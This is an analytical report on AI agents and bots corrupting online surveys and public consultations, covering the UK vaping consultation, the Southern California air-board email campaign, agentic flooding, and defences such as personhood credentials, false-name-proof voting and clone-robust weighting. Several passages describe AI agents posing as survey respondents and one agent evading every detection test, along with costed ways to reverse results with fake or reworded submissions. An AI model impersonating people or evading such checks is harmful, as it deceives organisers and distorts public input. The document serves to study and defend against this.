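Westwood and Samuel Frederick offered evidence from live respondents in early 2026, in a short reply to another group of researchers. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) describes this as an initial audit of one platform that checked typing speed and pasting for signs of AI use. Rothschild and colleagues object that the audit apparently didn't use established methods for discouraging AI help before reporting a rate, and that it came without the questionnaire, the sampling plan or the analysis. A more basic problem is that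 pasting can't show how many participants were fake, because a real person who copies an answer from a chatbot also pastes text.

Many real people do seem to use AI to answer open-ended questions. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with such a question. Westwood cites a 2024 Prolific sample in which 34.3% of respondents admitted using AI for these questions. Using AI may make their answers less personal, but neither figure is evidence that anyone voted twice.

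Gordon later led a study that found very few agents. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies contained text that a human probably didn't write, compared with around 16% of 400 responses from Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks. The flagged responses were poor and inconsistent, which suggests they came from older scripted bots, since the chatbots the team tested did better than humans on nearly every measure. Prolific funded the study and built the detection tool. Westwood, who declined an invitation to take part, points out that outsiders can't verify the results because Prolific hasn't let them use the tool.

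Zhang and colleagues' study is stronger because its data and materials are public and it measured how often the tests wrongly flag humans as AI. The researchers had 211 people take a survey in person, then ran the same survey on seven platforms. The table shows how many respondents failed at least one of the five most effective tests for AI.

| Source of respondents | Number | Failed at least one test |
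|---|---|---|
| People taking the survey in person | 211 | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 102 | 19.6% |
| MTurk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 41.0% |

The samples are small, and Prolific's rate isn't clearly different from the in-person rate. Some people at home will also have failed because they looked up or pasted an answer, while the tests may miss people who get only a little help, so the figures could overstate or understate the number of fake participants. Still, they show that the choice of supplier could matter more than anything else an organiser does about fakes.

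The study also shows how such responses might bias a survey about AI. Participants rated how ethical it is to use AI to complete online surveys. Those who failed the tests gave an average of 2.47, against 1.04 for those who passed. On MTurk, removing the suspect responses lowered the average from 2.33 to 1.22. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that undetected agents can distort results. Some of the gap could reflect real opinions, though, because people who let AI answer their surveys presumably do find it more acceptable.

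Fake participants can shift a result without anyone coordinating them, because agents that run on the same model tend to give similar answers. In Westwood's tests, 86.3% of the invented Americans named China as their country's main military rival when they had no instruction to favour anyone. If a hundred people who only wanted the survey fee used the same popular chatbot to answer a question about AI, they could all push the result towards the answers it tends to give. A hundred invented participants who answered at random would mostly shrink the lead of whichever side was ahead.

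Zhang and colleagues doubt that better agents are evading detection. Their tests caught every agent built by experts who hadn't seen the survey. An agent whose designer knew all the tests was never caught, but each survey cost $6.23 to run and paid only $1. That loss would deter people who take surveys for the money, but not an attacker who wants to change the result, because 101 fakes would cost only about $630. Getting 101 accounts into one sample is harder, and Zhang and colleagues report that the platforms with low failure rates have enrolment procedures that seem to prevent it. Identity checks at enrolment therefore protect a survey better than questions designed to catch agents.

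Open surveys lack this protection. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes a survey that researchers shared through clinics, professional bodies and social media in September 2025. They expected about 60 responses and had 32 after three weeks. In the fourth week the number jumped to 2,334, and they suspected that AI had generated most of them. A public consultation on what chatbots may say should plan for a similar surge, since even a specialist survey can attract one.

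### The UK vaping consultation

The UK consultation that asked for those written comments covered smoking and youth vaping and ran from October to December 2023. The health department received 118,756 responses, excluded 90,835 of them (about 76%) as the work of bots, and analysed the remaining 27,921.

On whether to restrict disposable vapes, 79.6% of valid responses agreed, 18% disagreed and 2.4% didn't know, a lead of 61.6 percentage points. If all 27,921 respondents answered the question, that lead was about 17,200 responses, and whoever sent the bots submitted roughly five times as many as they needed to erase it. If the department had counted every submission, support for restrictions would have dropped to about 19%, with 81% against.

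Nason Maani of the University of Edinburgh and Anna Gilmore of the University of Bath examined the case in the journal *Tobacco Control* in October 2026, using a freedom of information request. Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026), a news report on their paper, says that the flagged responses contained only multiple-choice ticks. All but two answered just three questions, and over 99.9% of those opposed the restrictions. Maani and Gilmore couldn't independently verify the department's classification or find out who was responsible.

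The evidence doesn't support the label "AI bots", which several news outlets used. The UK government reports that many responses were duplicates, that they arrived at high frequency from a small number of internet addresses, and that their data didn't fit the path a person takes through the form. A short script that repeatedly sends the same ticked answers would produce this pattern. Someone may have asked a chatbot to write the script, but nothing in the responses required a language model. IBTimes UK's *AI Bots Made Up 76% Of Responses* mentions heavily duplicated wording, which is hard to reconcile with responses that had no written answers. The University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) more cautiously describes the responses as bot-generated.

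The case is good evidence that somebody was willing to send 90,000 fake responses to a consultation, but not of what AI agents do now. The department found the responses because the attack was crude. An attacker who sent 17,200 varied and complete responses from different addresses would have been much harder to spot, although a 60% increase in volume might still have made the department suspicious.

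Far fewer fake responses could have changed the results of closer questions in the same consultation. On restricting vape flavours, 47% agreed and 51% disagreed, so about 1,100 fake responses would have produced a majority for restrictions. On exempting specialist vape shops from display rules, 48.5% said yes and 46.1% said no, so about 670 would have reversed the result. An organiser should run the formula for each question separately, since a consultation whose main result is hard to change can have other results that are easy to change.

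However, reversing a count doesn't necessarily reverse a decision. The government went ahead with powers to restrict flavours even though a narrow majority opposed restrictions. When setting policy, it also disregarded the views of 307 respondents who disclosed links to the tobacco industry, because of an international treaty obligation. Officials who feel free to overrule a real majority can also overrule a fake one, but this safeguard is missing when a developer automatically adopts every statement above a cut-off.

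### Emails to an air-quality board

In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution in a large part of Southern California, considered rules that would have put fees on gas furnaces and water heaters to encourage electric ones. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments*, more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules arrived through CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered platform for advocacy campaigns. An item before the board usually gets fewer than ten comments. The board rejected the rules by 7 votes to 5.

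The district's staff were suspicious and asked about 175 of the supposed senders whether they had written, according to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*. Of the five who replied, two confirmed their messages and three said they knew nothing about them.

Three denials out of five are very little evidence of how many emails were unauthorised. Even if the five people were a random sample of all the senders, the 95% confidence interval for the share who would deny writing their email runs from roughly 15% to 95%. If the true share were 15%, a sample of five would include three or more denials just under 3% of the time. If it were 95%, three or fewer denials would be about as rare. For 20,000 emails, the interval means anywhere from about 3,000 to 19,000 unauthorised messages.

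The five probably weren't a random sample either. People who find that a stranger has used their name have a good reason to reply, which would make denials too common among the answers, but invented people can't reply at all, which would make denials too rare. The district said it had too few responses to draw a firm conclusion. To estimate the share within 5 percentage points, it would need about 385 replies from randomly chosen senders. At a response rate of 5 in 175, it would have to contact around 13,500 people, so phoning a smaller number and trying each several times would make more sense.

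CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, told the Los Angeles Times that AI did not write the letters in this campaign, although clients were using the tool to write letters with AI in other campaigns. He suggested that the three people might have forgotten their messages after nearly a year. The company wouldn't explain how it produced the messages, citing confidentiality, but said elsewhere that the campaign had contacted over half a million people from its database of advocates. If so, 20,000 emails would be a response rate of about 4%, which a campaign could plausibly get from real supporters clicking a button.

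The district didn't establish that AI wrote the emails. The three denials are only about whether the senders agreed to them, which is a separate question.

The emails' effect is also uncertain. Insiders told the Los Angeles Times that they almost certainly influenced the board, and only two members would have had to change sides to reverse the 7–5 vote. But Matt Klink, the consultant who ran the campaign, points out that almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups also opposed the rules. The reversal formula doesn't apply here because board members weren't adding up emails. They usually get a handful, and without a random sample of residents they had no good way to judge what 20,000 meant.

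### Floods from people with real claims

Most of the extra text that governments now receive doesn't seem to come from campaigns like these. In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) define "agentic flooding" as a surge in the number or complexity of requests, caused by AI agents, that seriously strains a government service. They count ordinary chatbots as agents. They searched 12 countries and considered 2,288 services, but kept only cases where officials or another reputable source attributed a change in demand to AI, which left 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions.

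In 87% of the cases, people used language models to produce legal or official-sounding text cheaply, and they nearly always handled the rest of the process themselves. Most were ordinary people acting in good faith, such as Germans challenging benefit decisions in the social courts. A few cases involved organised campaigns, including mass requests for official documents and challenges to US voter registrations. In half the cases, requests became more numerous and also longer or more complicated. Some of the German court letters ran to over 4,000 pages.

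Schmitz and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't prove that AI caused any of the surges, and a few began before ChatGPT existed. The dataset may also over-represent written submissions, because officials can recognise a chatbot's style in a letter but not in a ticked box. A less clumsy version of the vaping consultation campaign could easily escape this kind of search.

Still, the cases are a reason not to treat AI-written text as a sign of fraud. Suppose a consultation on AI values receives 1,000 comments written with AI, 950 from real people and 50 from an attacker. A detector that flags 90% of AI-written text would remove 45 of the fakes and 855 genuine opinions. A California bill introduced in February 2026 would let public agencies ignore AI-generated feedback. Agencies that did so would also discard genuine opinions, unless they could tell comments that people wrote with AI's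 help from fabricated ones.

Real people can change a result as much as fake ones can. If 1,000 people take part in an open consultation and split 60–40, an advocacy group on the losing side can reverse the outcome by persuading 201 more supporters to join in, and an AI assistant that fills in the form for them makes this much easier. Those votes are all legitimate, but when taking part takes almost no effort, the result increasingly depends on who was asked to take part. Schmitz and colleagues expect the worst flooding in services that pay people, such as tax refunds and court claims. A consultation on chatbot rules pays nobody, so an unprompted rush of individuals is less likely there than one organised by an interested group.

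Officials under pressure may throw out too many submissions. Schmitz and colleagues found that authorities in Germany and Japan had dismissed consultation responses in batches, and the Japanese authorities also blocked submissions from certain internet addresses. These measures are quick and seem to work, but they can silence real people who used the same tool or network as a campaign. An attacker who expects to lose could also exploit them by sending a crude flood of fakes in support of the other side, hoping that officials discard the genuine comments too. The UK health department could avoid that mistake because the bots' responses differed so clearly from the other 27,921. When fakes look like everyone else's answers, an organiser has to find out who sent them or limit how much similar ballots can add to the result.

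## Checking for real people and discounting copies

Checking that each submission comes from a different person excludes some honest participants. The alternative is to combine submissions so that copies add little, but this reduces the influence of people who sincerely agree.

### Ways to tie a submission to a person

| Method | What it stops | What it asks of honest participants | Whom it excludes |
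|---|---|---|---|
| Invited random sample | Fake identities and organised volunteers from outside the sample | A reply to an invitation | Everyone the draw misses, including people on no address list |
| Managed panel | Accounts created for one survey | Enrolment and repeated checks | People who don't join panels, often because they are rarely online |
| Contacting some senders afterwards | Large-scale use of strangers' names | Contact details, and a short call for some | Nobody, unless the organiser discards unconfirmed submissions |
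| Identity documents | Invented people and double enrolment | A name attached to their opinions | People without documents, or unwilling to show them |
| Personhood credential | Double enrolment, without revealing names | Obtaining and looking after the credential | People without a suitable device, or whom no issuer will certify |

An invited random sample gives the strongest protection, because an attacker can't choose to enter it. If an organiser writes to 10,000 of a country's 250 million adults, an attacker with 1,000 accomplices has about a 4% chance that even one of them gets a letter. Each letter needs a single-use code. The method is slow and expensive, and the people who reply, perhaps a tenth of those invited, may think differently from the rest. Someone who receives a letter can also let an AI agent answer it.

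A managed panel offers a weaker version of this protection. If a survey company draws 1,000 people at random from its 100,000 members, an attacker needs about 9,100 fake accounts in the panel to get 91 into the sample, enough to reverse a 55–45 split. But if members pick surveys from a list, the attacker can send every account to the same one. Zhang and colleagues' comparison of survey platforms suggests that enrolment checks also vary a great deal.

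Open consultations have neither protection. Chris Schmitz, who led the study of agentic flooding, suggests letting every citizen "say one thing" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*). To enforce that limit, the organiser needs some way to recognise a citizen who comes back.

Conitzer and Yokoo (2010), in *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations*, review simple ways to stop one person from registering several times. A limit on submissions from one internet address has to be generous, because many people may share the address. Puzzles that separate humans from computers never stopped anyone from registering several times by hand, and AI agents can now solve many of them. Researchers also tried memory tests that a person was supposed to be able to pass only once, but the results were too unreliable to use. These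 obstacles may deter a spammer who needs a million accounts, but a few extra identities are enough to change the result of a close vote.

Official documents are harder to fake, but Conitzer and Yokoo expected that requiring them would make most online services fail, because people fear identity theft or want to stay anonymous. A consultation on AI values may ask what a chatbot should say about sex, religion or politics, so requiring documents would give people with unpopular views the most reason to stay away.

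The organiser can limit the intrusion by checking only some participants. Conitzer's *Limited Verification of Identities to Induce False-Name-Proofness* proposes testing whether selected groups of submissions come from different people and discarding some if they don't. In a 550–450 vote, for example, an organiser who confirms that 451 of the supporters are different people doesn't need to check anyone else, because the supporters would win even if every opponent were real.

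### Proving that you are one person without saying which

A personhood credential is meant to prevent double enrolment without giving the organiser a list of names. Designs differ, but a typical one works like this:

1. An issuer, such as a government office, checks once that the applicant is a real person who doesn't already hold a credential.
2. The applicant's phone stores a secret key that the issuer has certified.
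3. When the person joins a consultation, the phone combines the key with the consultation's name to produce a code, and adds a cryptographic proof that a valid credential lies behind it.
4. The organiser rejects any code that has already appeared.

Each person always produces the same code within a consultation, so a second attempt to take part fails. The person's code is different in the next consultation, and nobody can link the two.

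The check depends heavily on the issuer, because the organiser can't tell if the issuer certifies people who don't exist. If three issuers don't compare records, one person can hold three credentials. Someone who loses their phone needs a new credential, and the old one has to stop working or it could be used to cast a second vote.

The credential also doesn't show who is using it. An attacker could pay real people to lend theirs. At $20 each, the 101 votes needed to reverse a 55–45 split among 1,000 people would cost about $2,000. This is far more than the few dollars Westwood calculated for fake poll answers, but it wouldn't deter a company with a large stake in the result. But the attacker would have to recruit 101 people, any of whom might reveal the scheme.

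### How much a few phone calls can establish

An organiser who has already collected submissions can contact some of the supposed senders and ask whether they took part. Suppose a share p of the submissions is false, and every false one leads to a denial when the organiser makes contact. The probability of hearing no denials from n randomly chosen senders is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when p is roughly

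3 / n

With no denials among n answers, the organiser can therefore be 95% confident that the false share is below about 3/n. Sixty clean answers put it below 5%, and 300 put it below 1%. The 3/n shortcut is too cautious for very small numbers. For five clean answers it gives a limit of 60%, when the exact limit is about 45%. A single denial raises the limit to about 4.7/n.

The number of answers an organiser needs depends on how close the result is. If 550 submissions support a proposal and 450 oppose it, at least 100 of the 550 (18%) would have to be false to erase the majority. If 17 randomly chosen supporters answer and none proves to be false, the organiser can rule that out with 95% confidence. A 510–490 result would take 77 such answers, because only 20 of the 510 would have to be false.

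Non-response can ruin this calculation. Suppose 30% of the submissions come from invented people. The organiser contacts 200 senders, of whom 140 are real and 60 don't exist, and 40% of the real ones reply. That gives 56 confirmations and no denials, so the rule puts the share of invented senders below about 5%. This estimate is too low because invented people don't reply, so all 56 replies come from real senders.

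The response rate is a better clue. If people the organiser has already verified reply to such calls 40% of the time, and these senders reply only 28% of the time, the gap is what we would expect if 30% of the senders didn't exist. Real people who cared less about the subject could produce the same gap, so the organiser should use other means to contact a random sample of the senders who didn't reply. Where possible, it should look up their phone numbers or postal addresses independently, because an attacker who supplied the email addresses can have an AI agent confirm every submission.

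The Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers crack down on AI used in public comment* (2026) reports that ten people told the San Francisco Chronicle they hadn't written letters sent in their names to a Bay Area air regulator. Their denials are good evidence that somebody used other people's names there, but not of how many letters were false.

### What US lawmakers have proposed

California lawmakers responded to the air-quality campaigns by passing Senate Bill 1159 in August 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times, the bill bans knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person contacted a public agency, and frees agencies from having to treat messages from AI or bots as if they came from humans. The bill might not have covered the Southern California email campaign that prompted it, because the company behind the emails says it didn't use AI for them, and ordinary software can put a stranger's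 name on a letter.

The Comment Integrity and Management Act, a bill in Congress, covers public comments on draft federal regulations. Representative Clay Higgins introduced it in July 2026, and a House committee approved an amended version later that month by 24 votes to 19. Legis1 reports that the vote split entirely along party lines, with Republicans in favour. Higgins says in the House Oversight Committee's *Markup Wrap Up* (2026) that the problem of false profiles sending identical comments predates AI.

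The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9643* (2026), which the committee's chairman offered, would have agencies verify "to the greatest extent possible" whether a human being submitted each electronic comment. Agencies would also label mass comments, which the text defines as organised submissions of identical or substantively identical comments from different signatories. The human test would sensibly accept a comment that a person wrote with a chatbot, but it would also accept 50 comments that one person personally submitted under 50 names.

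As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026) let agencies publish one representative copy of a mass comment along with the number of matching submissions. The substitute drops this option. Both versions leave agencies free to decide how much a mass comment should count.

### Voting rules under which extra identities never help

An organiser that can't verify identities could look for a false-name-proof aggregation rule, which is one where nobody ever gains by taking part under more than one identity. False-name-proofness is much harder to achieve than strategyproofness, and even a majority vote between two options doesn't have it.

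Suppose people vote for A or B under a rule that must give nobody a reason to stay at home or vote twice. An extra vote for A must never lower A's chance of winning, or some supporters would do better not to vote. Once A has one vote, another must never raise its chance, or a supporter would cast it under a second name. A's chance is therefore the same with one vote as with a hundred, and the same goes for B. So the rule has to treat a 100–1 vote like a 1–1 vote, and toss a coin if it favours neither option.

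The best available rule for two options, which Conitzer and Yokoo call the unanimity rule, adopts an option if everyone votes for it and otherwise tosses a coin. *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* (Conitzer, 2008) covers any number of options, for rules that treat the options alike and never leave anyone worse off for voting. Such a rule can draw two options at random, pick the one that all voters prefer, and toss a coin if they disagree. The only variation possible is to ignore the votes some of the time and draw a winner at random. If people vote on four drafts of a chatbot's rules and are not unanimous about any pair, each draft has a 1 in 4 chance of winning, however popular it is.

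Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, get a better result by assuming that every extra identity costs something. Let c be that cost divided by what winning is worth to the voter. When both options have at least one vote, their rule gives

chance that A wins = 1/2 + c × (votes for A − votes for B)

with limits of 0 and 1. One more vote raises the chance of winning by at most c, so it's never worth more than it costs. If winning is worth $100 to each person and an extra identity costs $1, c is 0.01 and a lead of 50 votes guarantees victory. As the electorate grows, the rule almost always chooses the majority's favourite, unless opinion is so evenly divided that the lead stays tiny.

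The protection depends on the participant with the most at stake. For a company that would gain $1 million from a favourable outcome and pays $10 per identity, c is 0.00001. To be safe against that company, the voting rule would have to give a 550–450 majority only a 50.1% chance of winning, and an option would need a lead of 50,000 votes to be certain of winning.

Supporters can also share the cost of fake identities. Wagman and Conitzer derive a second rule that resists this but follows the majority much less closely. With c at 0.01, a 550–450 majority is certain to win under the rule for individuals but has a 50.2% chance under the rule for coalitions.

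No public body would settle a policy this way, but the results show that an organiser who wants to follow the majority can't rely on a clever counting method when extra identities are easy to create. It has to make them hard or expensive to create, or find some other sign that submissions are linked.

### Giving near-copies less weight

Copies often resemble each other, and clone-robust weighting uses this resemblance to limit their influence. Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus*, develop it for posts in an online news feed. Their simplest version would work as follows for written submissions:

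1. Choose a measure of distance that places paraphrases close together.
2. Choose a cut-off and link every pair of submissions within that distance.
3. Put linked submissions in the same group if they also have the same links to all the others.
4. Divide the total weight equally among the groups, then equally within each group.
5. Repeat this for many cut-offs up to a maximum, and average the weights.

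The averaging prevents a small change of wording from causing a sudden jump in weight. Under equal weighting, an attacker's share approaches 100% as copies accumulate. Clone-robust weighting caps that share at a level that depends on how varied the copies are, not how many there are. In a small artificial test, an attacker added 20 variants of one post to a feed of 26 posts, so the variants made up close to half of the enlarged feed. Clone-robust weighting cut the attacker's share to roughly that of a few independent posts.

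Suppose a consultation on whether a chatbot may offer political opinions receives 1,000 submissions. Of these, 600 are varied, with 240 in favour and 360 against. The other 400 are near-identical letters in favour. The table shows how the result depends on the letters when each varied submission counts as its own group.

| Treatment of the 400 letters | Weight in favour | Weight against | Share in favour |
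|---|---|---|---|
| Each counts fully | 640 | 360 | 64% |
| They form one group | 241 | 360 | 40% |
| An attacker rewords them into 40 groups of ten | 280 | 360 | 44% |
| An attacker rewords them into 121 groups | 361 | 360 | 50.1% |

In the second row there are 601 groups, and each letter has 1/400 of the weight of a varied submission, so the discount reverses the result. The last row shows the discount's limits. An attacker needs 121 submissions that look different, the same as the number of fake votes it would need without the discount, and an AI agent can easily supply them. Berriaud and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may place copies just beyond the maximum distance. The organiser can increase that distance, but genuine submissions are then grouped together too.

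A high maximum distance can even result in counting arguments instead of people. Suppose each of the 360 opponents gives one of six reasons, while each of the 240 supporters gives one of 24. If each reason becomes a group and the letters add one more on the supporters' side, supporters have 25 of the 31 groups, or 81% of the weight, although opponents outnumber them among the varied submissions.

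Copies can also distort a process when they are among the options people judge. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) study near-identical AI answers in the data that trains a reward model. Standard training ranks answers in order of their average win rate in head-to-head comparisons. Suppose 60% of people prefer a direct answer to a cautious one, 60% prefer the direct answer to a vague one, and 75% prefer the cautious answer to the vague one. The direct answer wins 60% of its comparisons on average and the cautious one 57.5%. If somebody adds a near-copy of the vague answer, the direct answer stays at 60% but the cautious one rises to 63.3% and takes the lead, even though nobody has changed their mind or cast a false ballot.

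Procaccia and colleagues solve this by weighting each answer according to how much of the range of possible answers lies closer to it than to any other. The two vague answers then roughly share one answer's weight, and the direct answer stays ahead. They tested the method on descriptions of Paris, using a language model in place of human judges. Adding near-copies changed the top topic from romance to art under standard training, but hardly changed the weighted method's scores. An organiser who lets participants propose answers or statements should therefore check for copies among the proposals as well as the ballots.

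Verified identities don't prevent copies from crowding out other arguments. *Rules Before Oracles* (Syed, Zanker and Silaghi, 2026) simulated a poll in which authenticated participants submit arguments and each voter sees a short selection. When a coalition flooded the poll with similar arguments, a voter's selection covered 34% of current reasons, down from 81%. Adjusting for the number of separate authors behind the arguments raised coverage only to 44%.

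### Counting sources of evidence instead of reports

Similar wording is a poor guide to whether submissions are independent. Two people may describe the same problem in the same words because both experienced it, while an AI system can turn one rumour into a hundred quite different stories. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, therefore asks whether a report adds any information about the matter beyond what earlier reports provided. A report that adds none should not change the conclusion, however original it looks.

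Suppose two reports both state that a chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, each source is right 70% of the time, and the claim was as likely as not beforehand. If the second report is a copy of the first, the probability that the claim is true remains 70%. If the reports are independent, it rises to 84.5%:

0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.845

The text is identical in both cases, so no method that uses only the text can always give the right answer. An organiser needs to find out where the reports came from, for instance by asking people whether they saw the problem themselves or read about it.

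Reports with a common source can still add something, because each reader may notice a different detail. In Bara's basic model, m such reports are worth

m / (1 + ρ(m − 1))

independent ones, where ρ is the share of a report's error that comes from what the reports have in common. If ρ is 0.01, 400 reports are worth about 80. If it is 0.1, they are worth about 10, and if it is 0.5, only 2. A small common influence therefore matters a lot when there are many reports.

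Bara tested the problem by having a small language model estimate a fictional company's revenue from short memos. The estimates were then combined using a method that assumed the reports were independent. With one report, the method's 95% ranges contained the true figure 94% of the time. With 32 reports based on the same memo, the ranges were far too narrow and contained it only 26% of the time. With 16 reports from 16 separate memos, they contained it 93% of the time.

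A filter that grouped reports by similarity didn't solve this. Changing the style of the explanations altered the average number of groups it found by 1.4, while a fourfold change in the number of real sources altered it by only 0.04. The test used one model and artificial documents, and deliberately made style a misleading guide to source, so other filters may do better on ordinary comments. People who gain influence by appearing independent also have a reason to hide what they copied, which makes sources harder to trace.

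### When many people sincerely agree

The main objection to all these discounts is that 400 matching letters may come from 400 people who mean what they signed. In the worked example, the true count would then be 640 to 360, and the discount would make the minority win. Berriaud and colleagues accept that their method can't avoid this. In their small test, six similar posts from independent users also lost weight. A busy person who signs a supplied letter gets 1/400 of the influence of someone with the time and confidence to write their own.

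RadicalxChange's *Building the Canals Before the Flood* describes a recent case in Sydney, where the operators of a go-kart track feared losing their lease and appealed for support on social media. The city received 3,682 submissions, many written with AI. The previous record was 800. Almost all the submissions supported the track. If they came from real supporters, the council learned something from their number, although the later ones probably contained no new arguments.

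Whether the discount is fair depends on what the organiser is trying to learn. If it wants reasons, it can read one of 400 copies of a letter and lose nothing, because they all give the same reasons. If it wants a headcount, each real person is separate evidence of what people think, even if they all use the same words. Bara's test agrees, since a second signature is further evidence of how many people are worried about a chatbot's medical advice, but not of whether that advice is dangerous.

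RadicalxChange prefers software that looks for positions supported across groups that usually disagree. It claims that "volume buys nothing" in such a system, because ten thousand matching letters register as one view. That makes sense for finding reasons and possible compromises, but it overstates the system's security. As the earlier Polis calculation showed, a few fake participants can still have a large effect if the software places them in a small group.

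Officials sometimes say they consider only the reasons people give. The Paypers' *401(k) rule comments draw congressional probe call* reports on a 2026 US proposal to make riskier investments easier to offer in workplace pensions. Of roughly 47,000 comments, nearly 12,000 supporting the proposal showed signs of coordination. They followed five templates and arrived in near-equal volumes over one week, and at least two bore the names of dead people. The Department of Labor replied that it considers the substance of comments, not who sent them or how many there were. If so, the 12,000 comments amount to about five arguments, and senders gain very little by using false names. But the department then shouldn't cite those comments as evidence of public support.

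An organiser who wants both reasons and a headcount should collect them separately. They could invite a random sample to vote on the proposals and let anyone submit arguments. Software could group the arguments, and the organiser could publish one copy from each group with the number of signatures and how many they had verified, much as the original House bill allowed. Readers could then judge each argument separately from how much support it has.

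### Real people with calculated ballots

Identity checks and discounts for copies both fail to catch a verified person who misreports their values on the advice of a strategic AI adviser. This is true even when one adviser coordinates many people, because the adviser can give each person a slightly different ballot.

Discounts can create a new reason to misreport. In the worked example, a signer who rewrites the letter so that it no longer resembles the other 399 gets about 400 times as much weight. An honest supporter with a chatbot can do this in seconds. If the organiser applied the same discount to identical sets of ratings, people could gain weight by changing an answer they cared little about, which would give them a reason to lie even under an otherwise strategyproof rule such as the median. The organiser should therefore apply the discount to arguments and count each verified person's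 ballot in full.

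## Letting an AI agent speak for a person who agrees

Counting every verified person's ballot in full makes sense if that person chose the answers on it. But an AI delegate may answer for someone who has never read the question.

The main argument for delegates is that people don't have time. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving each mutual fund investor an AI representative that learns their preferences and votes on everything. Small investors can't study the hundreds of proposals that shareholders vote on each year, and when the fund company Vanguard let investors choose a ready-made voting policy, only 2% of those eligible did so. A developer that revises its model's rules several times a year would have a similar problem, because few people will answer a long questionnaire every time.

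Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, add that delegates could discuss technical subjects that most people would need training to follow, and confidential information that companies and governments can't share with the public. To test how people feel about being represented, they also had 746 Americans help divide a budget among four priorities on topics such as privacy or deepfakes. Each person tried three processes in random order: joining a text discussion with four AI agents, sending a delegate to such a discussion after a short interview, and giving their views to a model that wrote the policy alone.

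Average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 for taking part directly, 6.9 for the delegate and 6.1 for the single model. Participants rated the delegate process about as fair as taking part themselves. Anthis and colleagues report that delegates closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single model and direct participation, based on a questionnaire after each process. Delegates closed just over half the gap on the ten-point scale above, and 40% on ratings that people gave during the discussions. Nobody in the study talked with other humans, so it can't show how delegates compare with an ordinary meeting. Participants split evenly when asked to imagine choosing between the two.

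### A standard for representing someone

People can be satisfied with a delegate that gets them wrong. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, offer a stricter test. The Google DeepMind researchers use "digital representation" to mean simulating a person's part in a group decision so that the process turns out equivalently. They define three ways in which a delegate could be equivalent to the person:

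- It behaves identically. In every situation, it is exactly as likely as the person to produce any given message.
- It has an identical effect at every step. Its messages may differ, but each move leads to an equally good position, for every way of valuing positions that the test includes.
- It leads to equally good results. Individual steps may differ, but by the end the participants can expect outcomes that are worth as much to them.

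Jarrett and colleagues prove that each definition accepts every delegate that the one before it accepts. If the test includes every conceivable process and every way of valuing positions, the step-by-step definition becomes as strict as identical behaviour. The definition based on results can still be looser, because a process may ignore some features of a message, such as its style. They therefore prefer it, and measure how far a delegate falls short of it roughly like this:

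shortfall = largest gap between the expected payoffs with the person and with the delegate, across all the processes considered

So a delegate doesn't have to copy anyone's words, but it does have to lead the process to an equivalent outcome.

In a large consultation, even a delegate that votes at random can meet this standard. If 1,000 people vote 600 to 400, no single ballot changes the result, so the random delegate passes. But if all 1,000 people sent such delegates, either side would be equally likely to win. A useful test therefore has to replace many people with delegates at once and include close contests. It should also compare each delegate's ballot with the person's own, since developers publish individual ballots and researchers read them as opinions.

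### Training a model to write someone's critique

Jarrett and colleagues tried this on data from the Habermas Machine, the AI mediator described earlier. The data covered 1,662 discussions among 2,290 people in the UK, in groups of three to five.

The researchers trained two language models, with 1 billion and 30 billion parameters, to write only the participants' critiques of the mediator's draft statement. The models were given the person's opinion on the question, the draft, and what the same person had written in other debates. The researchers tested them on 330 discussions whose participants and questions were not in the training data. A person's past opinions and critiques improved the models' predictions of their critique much more than demographic details did, which suggests that a delegate needs a record of what its user thinks and can't rely on age, income and voting history.

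When critiques from the trained models replaced those of one person or the whole group, predicted approval of the final statement fell little or not at all. Critiques from the untrained versions lowered it significantly. A separate language model also compared the final statements with the originals. By that measure, replacing one person made little difference whichever model wrote the critique, apparently because the mediator tends to disregard outliers. When everyone was replaced, the larger trained model had a clear advantage.

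An agent can meet the outcome standard without representing the person it speaks for. In one example, a participant supported a tax on great wealth but worried that a severe one would drive rich people abroad. The larger trained model repeated that worry in its critique, while the smaller one just agreed with the draft. If the mediator would have ignored the worry anyway, both critiques lead to the same statement, even though only the larger model's represents the participant.

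The experiment is also limited because people still wrote the opinions themselves, and a model predicted their approval of the results. Jarrett and colleagues call for human validation. They say they built the representatives to simulate a process and improve it before people use it, and that they do not advocate using them as substitutes for human accountability.

### From predicting choices to augmented democracy

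Researchers working on "augmented democracy" had earlier studied whether a model could predict policy choices. Augmented democracy is the idea of using software agents to let citizens take part more often and on individual policies, instead of choosing between whole party programmes. In *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024) studied such predictions using 8,719 choices by 267 Brazilians between pairs of proposals from the 2022 presidential campaign.

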